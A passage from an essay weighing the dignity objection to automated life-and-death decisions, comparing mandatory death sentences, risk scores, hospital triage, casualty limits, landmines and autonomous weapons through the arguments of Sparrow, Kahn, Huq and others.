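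On the day the law passed, the Association for Civil Rights in Israel asked the High Court to annul it (DW, 2026). Israel had carried out only two executions in its history, the last in 1962 (Cohen and Shany, *Cruel and Unusual*, 2026).

Both laws can be criticized as discriminatory, and that criticism would hold even if judges had full discretion. Fixing the sentence makes the discrimination worse, because a judge cannot find that a particular member of the targeted group does not deserve to die. Human beings wrote both laws, which shows that rule-makers' understanding of death does not protect the people subject to a rule if the rule-makers do not care about all of them.

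### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, apply the idea behind *Woodson* to learned models. Any such model, however accurate on average, will be wrong for some people, and usually nobody can tell in advance which ones. They argue that a decider should therefore not presume that the model suits the person in front of them. If the harm could be grave, the decider should presume that the person is an exception and act only after taking enough care to rule that out. Cen and Raghavan connect the right to be an exception with dignity, understood as respect for what is particular about each individual.

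Their test has three factors. *Harm* determines how demanding the other two are, so a prison sentence requires far more care than a film recommendation. *Individualisation* is the amount of relevant information about the person that the decider takes into account. *Uncertainty* is how much remains unknown after that. More data could reduce the uncertainty that comes from missing information, but some uncertainty would remain however much data there was. Cen and Raghavan imagine officials who must decide at birth whether to lock a child up for life in case it later commits murder. Even if they knew everything about the newborn, it would still be wrong to act on a prediction about a life that has not happened yet.

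Using more facts about a defendant can increase uncertainty. Twenty yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,048,576 types. If a state has records of 10,000 past defendants, at least 99% of those types include none of them, so a model that uses all twenty facts must usually rely on people who match the defendant on only some facts.

On this account, a decision can violate someone's right even if it is correct. If a judge sentenced people by tossing a coin, some would get the sentence they deserved, but the judge would have taken no care over any of them. A careful decision does not necessarily violate the right if it turns out to be wrong. Like the dignity objection, the right concerns more than errors, but it does not rule out machines. A model may make the decision if it uses enough information about the person and the result is certain enough given the harm at stake.

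Cen and Raghavan use the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The court consulted a risk score whose workings were a trade secret, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to an individual sentence. Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016, partly because he could have checked the information about himself that went into the score. Cen and Raghavan reply that correct inputs and good average accuracy do not show that the score suited Loomis. They would require people who use a score to justify it beforehand and allow defendants to contest it afterwards, much as patients' charities wanted for the liver score.

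It is less clear why this right should apply only to data-driven rules. Cen and Raghavan answer that a model can repeat a mistake on a huge scale and that its exceptions are hard to foresee. Those are good reasons to watch models closely. But in the invented case where human deciders wrongly kill 100 people a year and a machine would wrongly kill 40, the humans have not ruled out exceptions very well either, so a right based on respect for the individual should bind them too.

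### Does a jury generalise as well?

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer doubted that judging people as individuals is an alternative to judging them by generalisations. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), he discussed a rule that made American airline pilots retire at 60. Testing each pilot would still rely on generalisations, even if it seems more respectful, because a slow reaction in a test shows only that the pilot belongs to a group more likely to make dangerous mistakes. The tests replace one generalisation about age with several about reflexes, eyesight and hearts, though these may predict better.

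A juror who decides that a defendant feels no remorse because he stared at the floor is also relying on a belief about how remorseful people behave, and probably a poor one. Texas asks jurors in capital cases whether the defendant is likely to be violent in the future, which is a prediction. A model that used thousands of facts might make that prediction more accurately than twelve people who have never checked their predictions against what happened.

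Schauer's argument works less well for blame than for prediction. Waxton's threat to kill Woodson was a reason to blame Woodson less for being in the car, not evidence of what people like Woodson tend to do. A juror who takes the threat into account does apply a general principle, that threats reduce responsibility, but the principle is moral rather than statistical. Someone could accept everything Schauer says about prediction and still think that North Carolina owed Woodson a decision that took the threat into account.

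It also matters whether the defendant can raise a circumstance that nobody anticipated. When the Court decided *Shuman*, Nevada's new statute listed six mitigating circumstances, including youth and duress, and then added "any other mitigating circumstance". A model with a thousand fixed inputs has no equivalent of that final entry. Cen and Raghavan similarly argued in 2022 that a judge can consider that a defendant has children to support, while most learned models cannot use a fact outside their inputs. Language models have since weakened this contrast, because they can read a letter or a plea about a circumstance that nobody listed.

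So a machine could consider more facts about a defendant than a jury does, and might be less likely to forget them. But it might give those facts the wrong weight. Engineers couldn't check the weighting against outcomes, as a bank can check its lending decisions against repayments, because no later event shows whether a murderer deserved to die. If they fitted the model to past verdicts like those in Georgia, the model would treat the killing of a white person as worse, and considering thousands of facts would make its sentences more individual but no less racist. If they instead wrote moral principles for the model to follow, they would have to answer for those principles as legislators do.

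A machine that handled these problems well would also ease Blackmun's dilemma, because it could consider each defendant in detail and still give the same sentence in cases alike in every relevant way. It would not satisfy someone who thinks a prisoner is entitled to a hearing from another person. In a 1987 case, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a death sentence should reflect a "reasoned moral response" to the defendant and the crime. A machine might one day meet that standard if it requires only weighing the right reasons, but giving the machine more facts will not help if somebody must face the prisoner and take responsibility for the answer. The capital cases do not settle which of these dignity requires, because every sentencer in them was human.

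## Landmines, casualty limits and autonomous weapons

The prisoners in the capital cases had faced human jurors or judges, but in war some weapons already kill people whom nobody has looked at. A soldier who buries an anti-personnel mine cannot know who will step on it, and may be dead by the time somebody does. Such weapons seem to share most of what Heyns disliked about death by algorithm, so critics of the dignity objection often cite them.

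### Weapons that hit unidentified people

Artillery crews often fire at map coordinates without seeing the people they are firing at. An officer may launch a cruise missile at a point 1,000 km away without knowing who is there. In *Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect in Warfare* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2016), Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, gives the example of CAPTOR, an American naval mine that could release a torpedo when its sensors detected a submarine.

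Saxton (2016), in *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?*, adds that more than 30 countries use weapons such as Phalanx, a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles under human supervision. He asks whether infantrymen killed by machine guns in the First World War died with much more dignity than soldiers killed by autonomous guns would. They probably did not, but the dignity objection concerns how someone became a target, and a person's careful decision can still lead to a horrible death.

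The weapons differ in what is left open after the last human decision.

| Weapon | Last human decision | What then determines who is hit |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery or cruise missile fired at coordinates | Seconds to hours before | Who is at that place |
| Anti-personnel mine | Days to decades before | Who steps on it |
| Autonomous weapon | Minutes to days before | Whom its software classifies as a target |

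Anti-personnel mines are the closest comparison to autonomous weapons, since in both cases nobody chooses the victim. But a mine explodes under pressure whether a child or a soldier steps on it, while an autonomous weapon is supposed to tell them apart. Someone who objects only to machines that handle people as data could therefore accept the mine and reject the autonomous weapon. That would be consistent, but it is hard to see why using a weapon that cannot recognise a child would be more respectful.

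### How a casualty limit works

Critics can also point to how armies plan for civilian deaths. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but they do not give a number. Some armed forces set a number of civilians that a strike may be expected to kill before a more senior person must approve it. American planners have called this the non-combatant casualty cut-off value.

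Suppose planners want to bomb a house that a militia commander uses, and the blast would also damage the two houses next door. From their tables, they estimate that each house holds six people at night and two during the day, and they expect half of the people in the damaged houses to die. A night strike would then kill six neighbours on average and a daytime strike two. If the limit is five, the local commander may approve the daytime strike but must refer the night strike to a higher commander.

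The limits have varied widely. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. That July, the New York Times reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all. In 2016 USA Today reported that, in several areas, the United States was permitting strikes against the Islamic State that were expected to kill up to ten civilians.

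In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an Israeli order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike on Gaza. In earlier wars the limit had sometimes been five, and many strikes had gone ahead only if officers expected no civilian deaths. The Israeli military acknowledged its rules had changed but said it had followed the law.

A casualty limit is only as reliable as the estimates of how many civilians a strike will kill. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal reported in 2017 that one in five of the coalition airstrikes they examined in northern Iraq killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged.

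These limits show that armies treat civilians as numbers. The planners in the example know the neighbours only as an average of six people to a house, and nobody asks whether these particular neighbours should be exposed to the bomb. But the limit is a mechanical rule about who must approve a strike, and it does not choose a target or order an attack. An officer must still decide whether killing the commander is worth two deaths, and a strike below the limit can be unlawful if its military value is small.

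The existence of these limits also doesn't show that they are permissible. Armies usually keep them secret, and families living near a target cannot challenge them, whereas patients have challenged NICE in court. A critic of the dignity objection who cites casualty limits is relying on a practice that many people would reject if they knew about it.

A human decision to kill can also involve very little deliberation. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a machine-learning system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, and they could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior suspect. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts examined each target independently.

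The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* argues that people who act on a computer's advice still respect those affected, to the extent that they make the decision themselves. If the +972 report is right, a person approved each strike, but 20 seconds is too short to learn much about the suspect or to weigh the neighbours' lives. Anyone who thinks dignity requires considering each person individually should object to such approvals almost as strongly as to full autonomy.

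### Nagel's demand and Sparrow's use of it

The philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay *War and Massacre* gives the best-known account of what soldiers owe to the people they attack. Nagel thought that some acts in war are wrong even if they would save lives, because we must respect the people we act against. In his view, whatever we deliberately do to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject", and he should be able to recognise it as directed at him.

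Nagel connected this to whether the attacker could justify the act to the victim. A soldier throwing a grenade at a machine-gunner could say, "It's either you or me." Nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn so that their government would have a reason to surrender. The soldier is responding to something the gunner is doing, whereas the bombing used the city's residents to put pressure on their government.

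Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, applies this to autonomous weapons. He first drops several common objections. In submarine warfare or air combat, where there are few civilians, he thinks machines might identify military targets more reliably than people do. Recognising an enemy who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight would still be difficult. But he accepts that autonomous weapons need not be indiscriminate, and looks for an objection that would hold even if they were accurate.

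Sparrow argues that, on Nagel's account, soldiers must acknowledge their enemies as people even while attacking them, and must respond to the facts that make them legitimate targets. This relationship seems to be missing when a machine decides to fire, because in a sense nobody has decided whether the target should live.

Sparrow acknowledges a weakness in this argument. It treats the robot as the killer, but one could equally see the robot as the tool of the officer who launched it. The officer does not know who will die, but neither does someone who launches a cruise missile at coordinates. When a soldier lays a mine, it may not yet be determined who the victim will be. If these people can still respect those they kill, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon apparently can too.

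Sparrow's partial answer is that people who promote autonomous weapons praise their ability to make complex decisions without human help. The more impressive those decisions are, the harder it is to call the weapon a mere tool for carrying out an officer's intentions. But he concedes that some planned weapons will probably have no agency at all, so he needs another argument for those.

Sparrow traces the disrespect to convention. What counts as mistreating a prisoner or desecrating a corpse depends partly on what people in a society understand by respect. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow thinks most people already regard sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person like vermin. If so, an officer who sends one does have a relationship with the target, but a disrespectful one.

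This also lets Sparrow answer the common reply that it makes no difference to the victim whether a Hellfire missile comes from an autonomous aircraft, a remotely piloted drone or a crewed helicopter. The explosion is the same, but he argues that an officer who sends out the autonomous aircraft is using the whole system as a weapon, so the way it finds its targets is part of how they die.

### Jenkins and Purves reply

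In their response *Robots and Respect*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) call the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. They see no moral distinction that would make launching an autonomous weapon worse than launching a cruise missile at unknown people, if the missile launch is compatible with respect. They also argue that if an army may send soldiers into a place, and machines would kill fewer civilians there, sending machines is consistent with an ordinary understanding of respect.

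Suppose soldiers would kill ten civilians by mistake while taking a town, and autonomous weapons would kill four. Sending the soldiers would give the enemy's troops human opponents, but six more civilians would die. The town's residents could reasonably ask why respect for enemy troops should matter more than respect for civilians. People who favor using the weapons can therefore appeal to dignity as well as to the number of deaths.

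Sparrow had already rejected this use of numbers. He argues that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse this by saying that others kill three. He thinks the standard might be perfection when innocent lives are at stake, and that we may reasonably demand it of people even though they seldom achieve it. He also doubts that civilians' preference for the safer weapon amounts to consent, since an army that will attack them either way has forced the choice on them.

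The point about negligence is right, but it concerns the soldier who pulls the trigger. A general choosing between soldiers and machines knows that both will make mistakes, so sending soldiers would not meet the standard of perfection either. Jenkins and Purves suggest that our inability to demand good conduct from a machine matters only if it leaves nobody responsible for the deaths. They add that using machines could spare young soldiers a moral burden that others have pushed onto them.

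The civilians' preference also counts for something even if it isn't consent. A patient who has to choose between two unpleasant operations has not chosen to be ill, but the surgeon should still perform the one she prefers.

Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), defends the idea that some weapons are *mala in se*, evil in themselves. He rejects the usual explanation, that such weapons inevitably kill civilians, because an army could lay anti-personnel mines around a base and fence off the area to keep civilians out. He also doubts that extreme suffering explains the category, because weapons that nobody has banned cause terrible suffering too. If a fenced minefield or an accurate robot is still evil, the reason must be what its use does to enemy soldiers.

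It is unclear how strict this prohibition is. In the interview, Sparrow said that an army should refuse to firebomb an enemy kindergarten even if the horror would end the war sooner and save lives. But those children are innocent, and the army would be killing them to frighten others. An autonomous weapon that works as intended kills a soldier whom a human could lawfully shoot, so a person can consistently reject bombing the kindergarten and accept the weapon.

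A further concession in the rejoinder is that only the most hardline opponents of consequentialism would keep a prohibition no matter how many lives were at stake. Sparrow prefers to say that using an evil weapon is a moral tragedy even when it saves lives. This view is more plausible than an absolute ban, but it also implies that saving enough lives could justify using the weapon. Others would require a much smaller benefit. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) calls it ethically problematic to reject autonomous weapons if they would kill fewer civilians and cause combatants less needless suffering than human soldiers do.

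### What the surveys show about convention

Sparrow's argument needs evidence that people see killing by robot as disrespectful. His main evidence was a 2013 survey of Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in which 39% strongly opposed and another 16% somewhat opposed robotic weapons that could choose targets and fire without human involvement. Revulsion could explain those answers, but so could fear of malfunctions or a dislike of war in general.

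A 2021 survey for the campaign against killer robots asked people in 28 countries about autonomous weapons. About 42% strongly opposed them and 19% somewhat opposed them. Of these opponents, 66% said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. That is about two in five of all respondents, which is a large group, but a convention with that level of support is much weaker than the one against mutilating the dead.

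The opposition may also shift easily. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became more supportive of autonomous weapons when told that other countries were developing them or that the weapons would protect American troops. Sparrow accepts that conventions of respect can change. Many people once considered submarine warfare deeply unethical, but navies now treat it as normal. Horror at the gas attacks of the First World War, however, helped establish a lasting prohibition. Sparrow wants a treaty partly to settle the convention on autonomous weapons before people get used to them.

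Jenkins and Purves grant that public aversion to a technology counts against it, but they do not think it should be decisive, especially if no sound moral distinction supports the aversion. Some feelings about respect deserve no weight. For example, if soldiers thought it degrading to be killed by women, their enemy would have no reason to keep women out of combat.

A more cautious reply is that a convention can create a reason even if it has no deeper justification, but that the reason is usually weak. Visitors who take off their shoes in a temple show respect for the worshippers, whether or not they share their beliefs. The custom matters because the worshippers matter, but a wounded man's life matters too, so a medic who sees him inside should run in without stopping to unlace her boots.

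Sparrow's corpse example suggests that some conventions are stronger than this. Few people would let an army mutilate the enemy's dead, even to save lives by frightening the survivors into surrendering. Yet if unburied bodies were spreading cholera, the army could burn them, even against the religious customs of the dead. The difference seems to be whether the army is trying to degrade them. An army that chooses autonomous weapons to save civilians is more like the one that burns the bodies, although people who see only the robots may not know why the army chose them.

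Sparrow's argument also does not match the opinions he cites. People who say that machines should not be allowed to kill probably mean, as Heyns did, that it would be wrong even if everybody got used to it, not that their society happens to regard it as insulting. Convention can give Sparrow a reason for a ban, but it does not show that these people are right.

### Looking for a property that condemns every autonomous weapon

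In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Kahn (2022) asks supporters of a complete ban to name a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that always violates dignity. He thinks they have struggled to agree on one. Mines also kill without anyone deciding to kill that person at that moment, so this obvious candidate is not unique to autonomous weapons.

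Kahn demands more than a supporter of a ban needs to show. The supporter must show that every autonomous weapon has the property and that the property always violates dignity, but not that other weapons lack it. If landmines have it too, they also violate dignity, which is roughly how Sharkey replies to such comparisons. The consistency argument therefore has force only against someone who wants to condemn autonomous weapons but keep landmines.

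The demand that the property always violate dignity is harder to meet. Kahn tests it with the example of an officer fighting a just war who has to capture a vital position. The only available soldiers will probably attack civilians, but the officer also has autonomous weapons that can reliably tell civilians from combatants. Kahn thinks dignity permits the officer to use the machines, and even requires it if capturing the position would prevent large-scale atrocities. He reaches the same conclusion when well-behaved soldiers are available but the machines are still more accurate.

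Kahn then grants for the sake of argument that being killed by a machine expresses contempt, as though the victim were a rodent that a robot had cleared from a derelict building. He separates basic dignity from less fundamental kinds. Torture and slavery violate basic dignity by damaging a person's ability to direct their own life. He argues that failing to protect civilians when a safer weapon is available probably violates their basic dignity too, while showing contempt for enemy soldiers violates only a lesser kind. Because basic dignity takes priority, he concludes that the officer should use the machines.

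Kahn probably draws the line in the wrong place. He says that the contempt itself does not stop soldiers from leading self-directed lives, and this is true, because it is the weapon that stops them, by killing them. But the same reasoning would make mutilating a corpse a minor matter, because the dead have no lives left to direct. And if a general sends competent soldiers who make a few more mistakes than a machine would, it seems strange to put that choice in the same category as torture. Even if the general owes civilians the safer weapon, sending soldiers instead may not violate the civilians' basic dignity.

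Kahn's main point can hold despite these doubts, because civilians have a claim not to be killed by mistake, and anyone who rejects accurate machines must explain why that claim should be overridden. He thinks dignity sometimes forbids autonomous weapons and sometimes requires them, depending on whether they act as a responsible soldier would. In July 2022, he thought few if any autonomous weapons could consistently tell civilians from combatants better than well-trained, conscientious soldiers.

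Zając argues that the relationship Nagel describes is missing from almost every form of modern combat, and he sees no reason why the victims of an invasion should have to form one with the invaders before shooting at them. He also rejects the comparison with vermin. Pest controllers do not accept surrenders or treat the wounded, but a weapon that complies with the laws of war must stop attacking anyone who surrenders or can no longer fight.

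On his account, enemy soldiers have a right to be treated in certain ways but no right to have their killers think certain thoughts. Few soldiers in history, even in just wars, have reflected on the full value of each life they took, and nobody could check whether they had. The laws of war already set out what respect requires in practice by forbidding pointless killing, the infliction of needless suffering and attacks on people who have surrendered.

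This is a strong argument against requiring a particular state of mind, but it assumes that the current laws of war cover everything soldiers are owed. Heyns and Sparrow are asking for a new rule, as campaigners against poison gas once did, so the rule's absence from existing law does not refute them. But it is hard for them to say what the rule would protect, since accepted weapons such as missiles don't give a soldier a hearing either.

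Zając takes more seriously the possibility that a human at close range might show a soldier mercy. In April 1865 General Ulysses S. Grant could have shelled a crowd of Confederate soldiers escaping across a bridge. He held his fire, partly out of pity and partly because he expected to capture them soon. Within a week his own men had to fight them again. Zając concludes that mercy towards armed enemies often moves the danger onto one's own comrades, who may be just as innocent.

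Children are the hard case for Zając. He describes an American unit in Afghanistan that refused to shoot a child of about six whom the Taliban were using as a lookout, even though this endangered the soldiers. He suggests that commanders could give machines rules of engagement that spare children, and could accept more risk to a machine than to a soldier. Such rules would save this child. But somebody must decide in advance which kinds of people to spare, while a soldier can show mercy in a situation that nobody anticipated.

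### The treaty against anti-personnel mines

The comparison with older weapons can also count against those weapons. Sparrow notes that many people are already uneasy about landmines and long-range killing, and that comparing them with robots may increase that unease. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons could conclude that armies should never have accepted mines. Most governments have in fact agreed to give up anti-personnel mines.

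The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and more than 160 states joined it. Its preamble states that these mines were killing or maiming hundreds of people a week, mostly civilians and especially children, and that they obstructed economic development and reconstruction and kept refugees from returning home. It cites the rules that prohibit needless suffering and require combatants to be distinguished from civilians. It does not mention dignity or include the objection that nobody decides to kill the person who steps on the mine.

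Harm to civilians explains what the treaty bans and allows better than the dignity objection does. The treaty bans mines that a person's presence sets off, but it allows a soldier to detonate the same type of explosive by remote control when an enemy approaches. That distinction fits the dignity objection, since it depends on whether a human chooses the victim. But the treaty also allows anti-vehicle mines, which kill the people in a truck without anybody choosing them. If the lack of a human decision had been the reason for the ban, these mines should have been illegal too. Anti-personnel mines are more dangerous to civilians, because someone walking to a well is much more likely to set one off than a mine built for tanks.

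Sparrow's example of a fenced minefield separates the two concerns. Suppose the fence holds, signs in the local language warn of the mines, and the army removes all the mines afterwards. An enemy soldier who climbs over and dies is killed without a human deciding it at that moment. But he had a warning and could have turned back, much like the hijackers whom the German judges distinguished from their passengers. An autonomous weapon that searches a forest for soldiers gives them no such choice. Someone could therefore accept the fenced mines and still object to the weapon, but the objection would be to the lack of warning, and a human sniper gives no warning either.

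The ban has also begun to weaken. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026, all citing the threat from Russia. In 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not let a state's withdrawal take effect while that state is at war.

When the Baltic and Polish defence ministers recommended leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, they promised to go on protecting civilians. They evidently thought that careful use could make mines acceptable, so they did not consider mines evil in themselves. Their decisions show how much a convention of respect can depend on feeling safe, which weakens Sparrow's hope of settling one about robots. They do not show that mines are permissible, since frightened governments can be wrong and the people most at risk from the mines include children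 too young to vote.

*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to spend two years elaborating an international instrument on autonomous weapons. Most had favoured a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. The parties settled on the word "elaborate" after some states objected to "negotiate".

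## Which differences between the cases hold up

Anyone who accepts some of the practices below but rejects automated decisions needs a feature that separates the two. Six candidates have come up.

| Case | Person identified when the decision falls? | Kills, exposes to risk or fails to save? | Everyone gains in prospect? | People wrote the criteria? | Human can make an exception? | Reasons public and open to challenge? |
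|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | No | Exposes to risk | Most people | Yes | Not for the victim | Yes |
| NICE's drug decisions | Only as a group | Fails to save | Most people | Yes | Yes, on clinical grounds | Yes |
| Pittsburgh's triage framework | Yes | Fails to save | Most people | Mostly | Hardly | Yes, but appeals are narrow |
| UK liver score | Yes | Fails to save | Unclear | Partly | Only by refusing a liver | Public, but hard to follow |
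| Germany's law on hijacked aircraft | Yes, when the minister gives the order | Kills | Most people | Yes | Yes | The law, but not the order |
| Mandatory death sentence | Yes | Kills | No | Yes | Not at sentencing | The law and verdict, but not the sentence |
| Anti-personnel mine | No, when a soldier lays it | Kills | No | Only a trigger | No | No |

Germany's driverless cars would need a separate row, since they mostly expose people to risk and nobody can intervene once a crash begins. An autonomous weapon would differ from the mine mainly because it classifies the person it is about to hit.

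### Testing the six features

Speed limits support the idea that it matters whether anyone knows who will die, because they trouble people less than anything else in the table. The hospital cases count against it, because a triage officer knows both patients' names and many American hospitals adopted a triage framework anyway. Landmines also count against it, since nobody knows who the victim will be when a soldier lays the mine, yet most governments have agreed to give them up. Knowing who will die distinguishes applying a rule from adopting one. It does not distinguish machines, or even rigid rules, from other ways of deciding, because a doctor who chooses between two patients by instinct also knows who they are.

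The difference between killing and failing to save has better support. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court would not let the air force shoot down innocent passengers, but it let doctors rank patients for ventilators. But the court also saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane with only hijackers aboard, and soldiers may lawfully shoot enemy combatants. The distinction makes hospitals a poor precedent for weapons, but it gives no reason to think killing by a machine is worse than killing by a soldier, since both kill.

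If the test is whether a practice improves everyone's prospects, an accurate machine can do better than some accepted practices. The machine in the invented case made everyone safer, as long as the risk fell evenly. Roads support this test, because most people gain from having them. The German aircraft law counts against it, because the judges rejected the law even though it improved most people's chances. A machine whose errors fall on a minority would fail the test, but so would a prejudiced committee, whether or not it followed a fixed rule.

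The difference in who wrote the criteria comes closer to setting machines apart. The liver score supports this distinction, because nobody at NHS Blood and Transplant decided to put older patients first. But North Carolina's legislators chose every word of their mandatory death penalty law, and that did not make it respectful. A computer can also apply a rule that people wrote. Huq (2020) adds in *A Right to a Human Decision* that people choose a learned model's goal, data and inputs, so human reasons enter before the model is used. He is right that people choose the goal, but nobody chose the individual weights.

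People may not know how much weight they give each factor either. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes findings that simple decision trees with only a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. A judge who unknowingly relies on three or four cues has not chosen their weights any more than an engineer has chosen those of a learned model. Unchosen weights are therefore a feature of learned models and some human habits, but not of machines in general.

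Woodson's case and the NHS's individual funding requests both suggest that people are owed a chance to be treated as an exception. Triage does not offer that chance, since the Pittsburgh triage officer may not act on principles outside the framework. Rigid rules deny people that chance whether or not a machine applies them. Woodson's case involved no computer, and a hospital that used a computer could let a doctor overrule it.

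Exceptions also have drawbacks. Huq reports that after *Booker* made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, sentences came to depend much more on which judge a defendant got. Differences between judges almost doubled in some places, and some studies also found wider racial gaps. In other studies, predictions of reoffending became less accurate when probation officers overrode a risk score. Because those studies measured predictions, they do not show that human judgment is worse at deciding what someone deserves, but they make it risky to assume that an override protects people.

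The last feature is whether people can learn the reasons for a decision and dispute them. NICE supports this distinction, because it publishes its reasons and allows appeals. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) also proposes a right to challenge AI decisions, based on due process, the procedural protection that American law gives people against the state. But human decisions can be closed too. Commanders set secret limits on civilian casualties, and the families near a target can't object. Huq points out that police officers often stop people without giving reasons and that the US Supreme Court usually gives none when it declines to hear a case. Orwat and colleagues note that when people can't understand a machine's decisions, the cause may be trade secrets or a lack of effort rather than the technology.

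### The clerk and the computer

These features usually change together, which makes it hard to tell which of them people object to. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and a public triage formula that gives it to the patient with the lower score. A clerk adds up the points and gets 1 for Ruth, the bus driver, and 2 for Martin, the accountant. The doctor on duty may override the result for any good reason the formula leaves out, including compassion, but does not, so Ruth gets the ventilator and Martin dies.

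The complaint that machines turn people into data also applies to the clerk, who never met Martin and handled him as a column of figures. If that treatment violates his dignity, it did so before the hospital bought a computer.

Now a computer replaces the clerk. It adds the same points and prints the same sheet for Martin's family, and the doctor keeps the same power to intervene. The only thing missing is a person who knows what death is, and the clerk was never supposed to let that knowledge affect the sum. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), would still see a loss, because she thinks a person must endorse such a decision as their own, aware of what it means for this patient's life. A clerk can in principle do that, but a computer can't. Heyns would probably not object yet, because he allowed that a real chance to override a machine might count as enough human control.

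Next, the hospital replaces the committee's points with weights fitted to the records of earlier patients, and publishes the weights. Martin's family may find that they are wrong or unfair. But if any of the four versions of the dignity objection applies now, it already applied before the change.

Then the hospital takes away the doctor's power to intervene. Martin drove an ambulance at weekends without pay. The formula takes off a point for essential workers in high-risk jobs, but only if the work is their occupation. If it had taken off that point for Martin, he would have tied with Ruth at 1. Before this step, a doctor could have noticed that he had taken the kind of risk the point was meant to recognise, and intervened. The demand for individualised consideration and Heyns's complaint about who decides both first apply here.

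The complaint about mercy applies here too, since nobody can now act out of compassion. But it is weak in a hospital, because showing Martin mercy would mean taking the ventilator from Ruth.

The hospital then switches to a model with millions of weights, and nobody can say why it chose Ruth. Again, any version of the objection that applies now already applied before the switch, but it is harder to know whether anyone has met the demand for individualised consideration. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which concern both what the decision-makers know and how they act on it. They think that automated systems sometimes violate these duties, and that this is a weighty reason against using opaque ones. The hospital can't be sure, for example, that the model didn't choose Ruth because of Martin's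 postcode. Martin's family would have much the same doubt if an experienced doctor had chosen Ruth on a hunch.

In the last step Martin is healthy, and the system kills him because it predicts that his death will protect other people. This treats him far worse. He can now make the complaint that the German judges recognised on behalf of airline passengers, that the state is using him as a means of saving others. Mercy also matters more, because sparing him no longer takes a ventilator from another patient, though it may leave other people in danger.

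| Version of the objection | Step at which it first applies | Would bringing back the clerk remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| People become data or objects | As data, before the computer arrives; as a means of saving others, when the system kills | No |
| The decider cannot understand death | When the computer replaces the clerk (Susienka) or when the override goes (Heyns) | Yes |
| Nobody considers the individual | When the override goes | No |
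| Nobody can show mercy | When the override goes | No |

A clerk who had to follow the formula and had no doctor to appeal to could not have considered Martin's weekends in the ambulance or shown him pity. An executioner working from a list of names would be using him just as the machine does. Only the complaint about who decides depends on the decider being a machine. The other three are about data, rigid rules or killing, and people were making them long before automation.

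### Does the objection prove too much?

European law already contains a right that resembles the dignity objection. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, lets people refuse a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Shany (2023) examines the right to a human decision as a possible new human right, reviewing the moral claims, analysis of the problem and political support behind it.

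Huq, an American legal scholar, thinks no general justification for such a right succeeds. He considers the arguments that human decisions are more accurate, that people need to take part in decisions about themselves, that machines fail to give reasons or to treat people as individuals, and that automation harms society more widely. On dignity, he argues that a human decider can be worse, because a machine does not act out of contempt. An official may rank a welfare claimant in minutes, air her failings in public and take a dislike to her.

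Huq also dismisses mercy as a basis for the right, since nobody is entitled to it. But Heyns was defending the chance to ask for mercy, and people can have a right to ask for something that nobody has to grant. A prisoner, for example, may be entitled to petition for a pardon but not to receive one.

A harder case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. One conscientious person investigated and found the error. Huq replies that we should ask whether the system was flawed, not whether it went wrong once. He argues that human reviewers would also overturn correct decisions, and that people with money or education would be the most likely to appeal. He suggests a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead, which would require good data and respect for due process,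 privacy and equality.

Others have taken up Huq's conclusion. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), predicts that people may one day demand a right to be judged by machines. Adam-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), agrees that that right has failed to protect either accuracy or dignity, but wants people involved in other ways, "before, after, and above the loop".

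Sparks and Jayaram's *Rule by Automation* (2022) gives a different reason for preferring machines. It draws on a tradition, associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which people are unfree if they depend on someone else's arbitrary will. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. An official with discretion has a little of the same power, whereas a computer that applies public rules has no will of its own. The computer could still carry out the will of whoever built it. To prevent that, the people's representatives would have to adopt the system, citizens would have to be able to contest its decisions, and it could consider only factors that everyone can accept.

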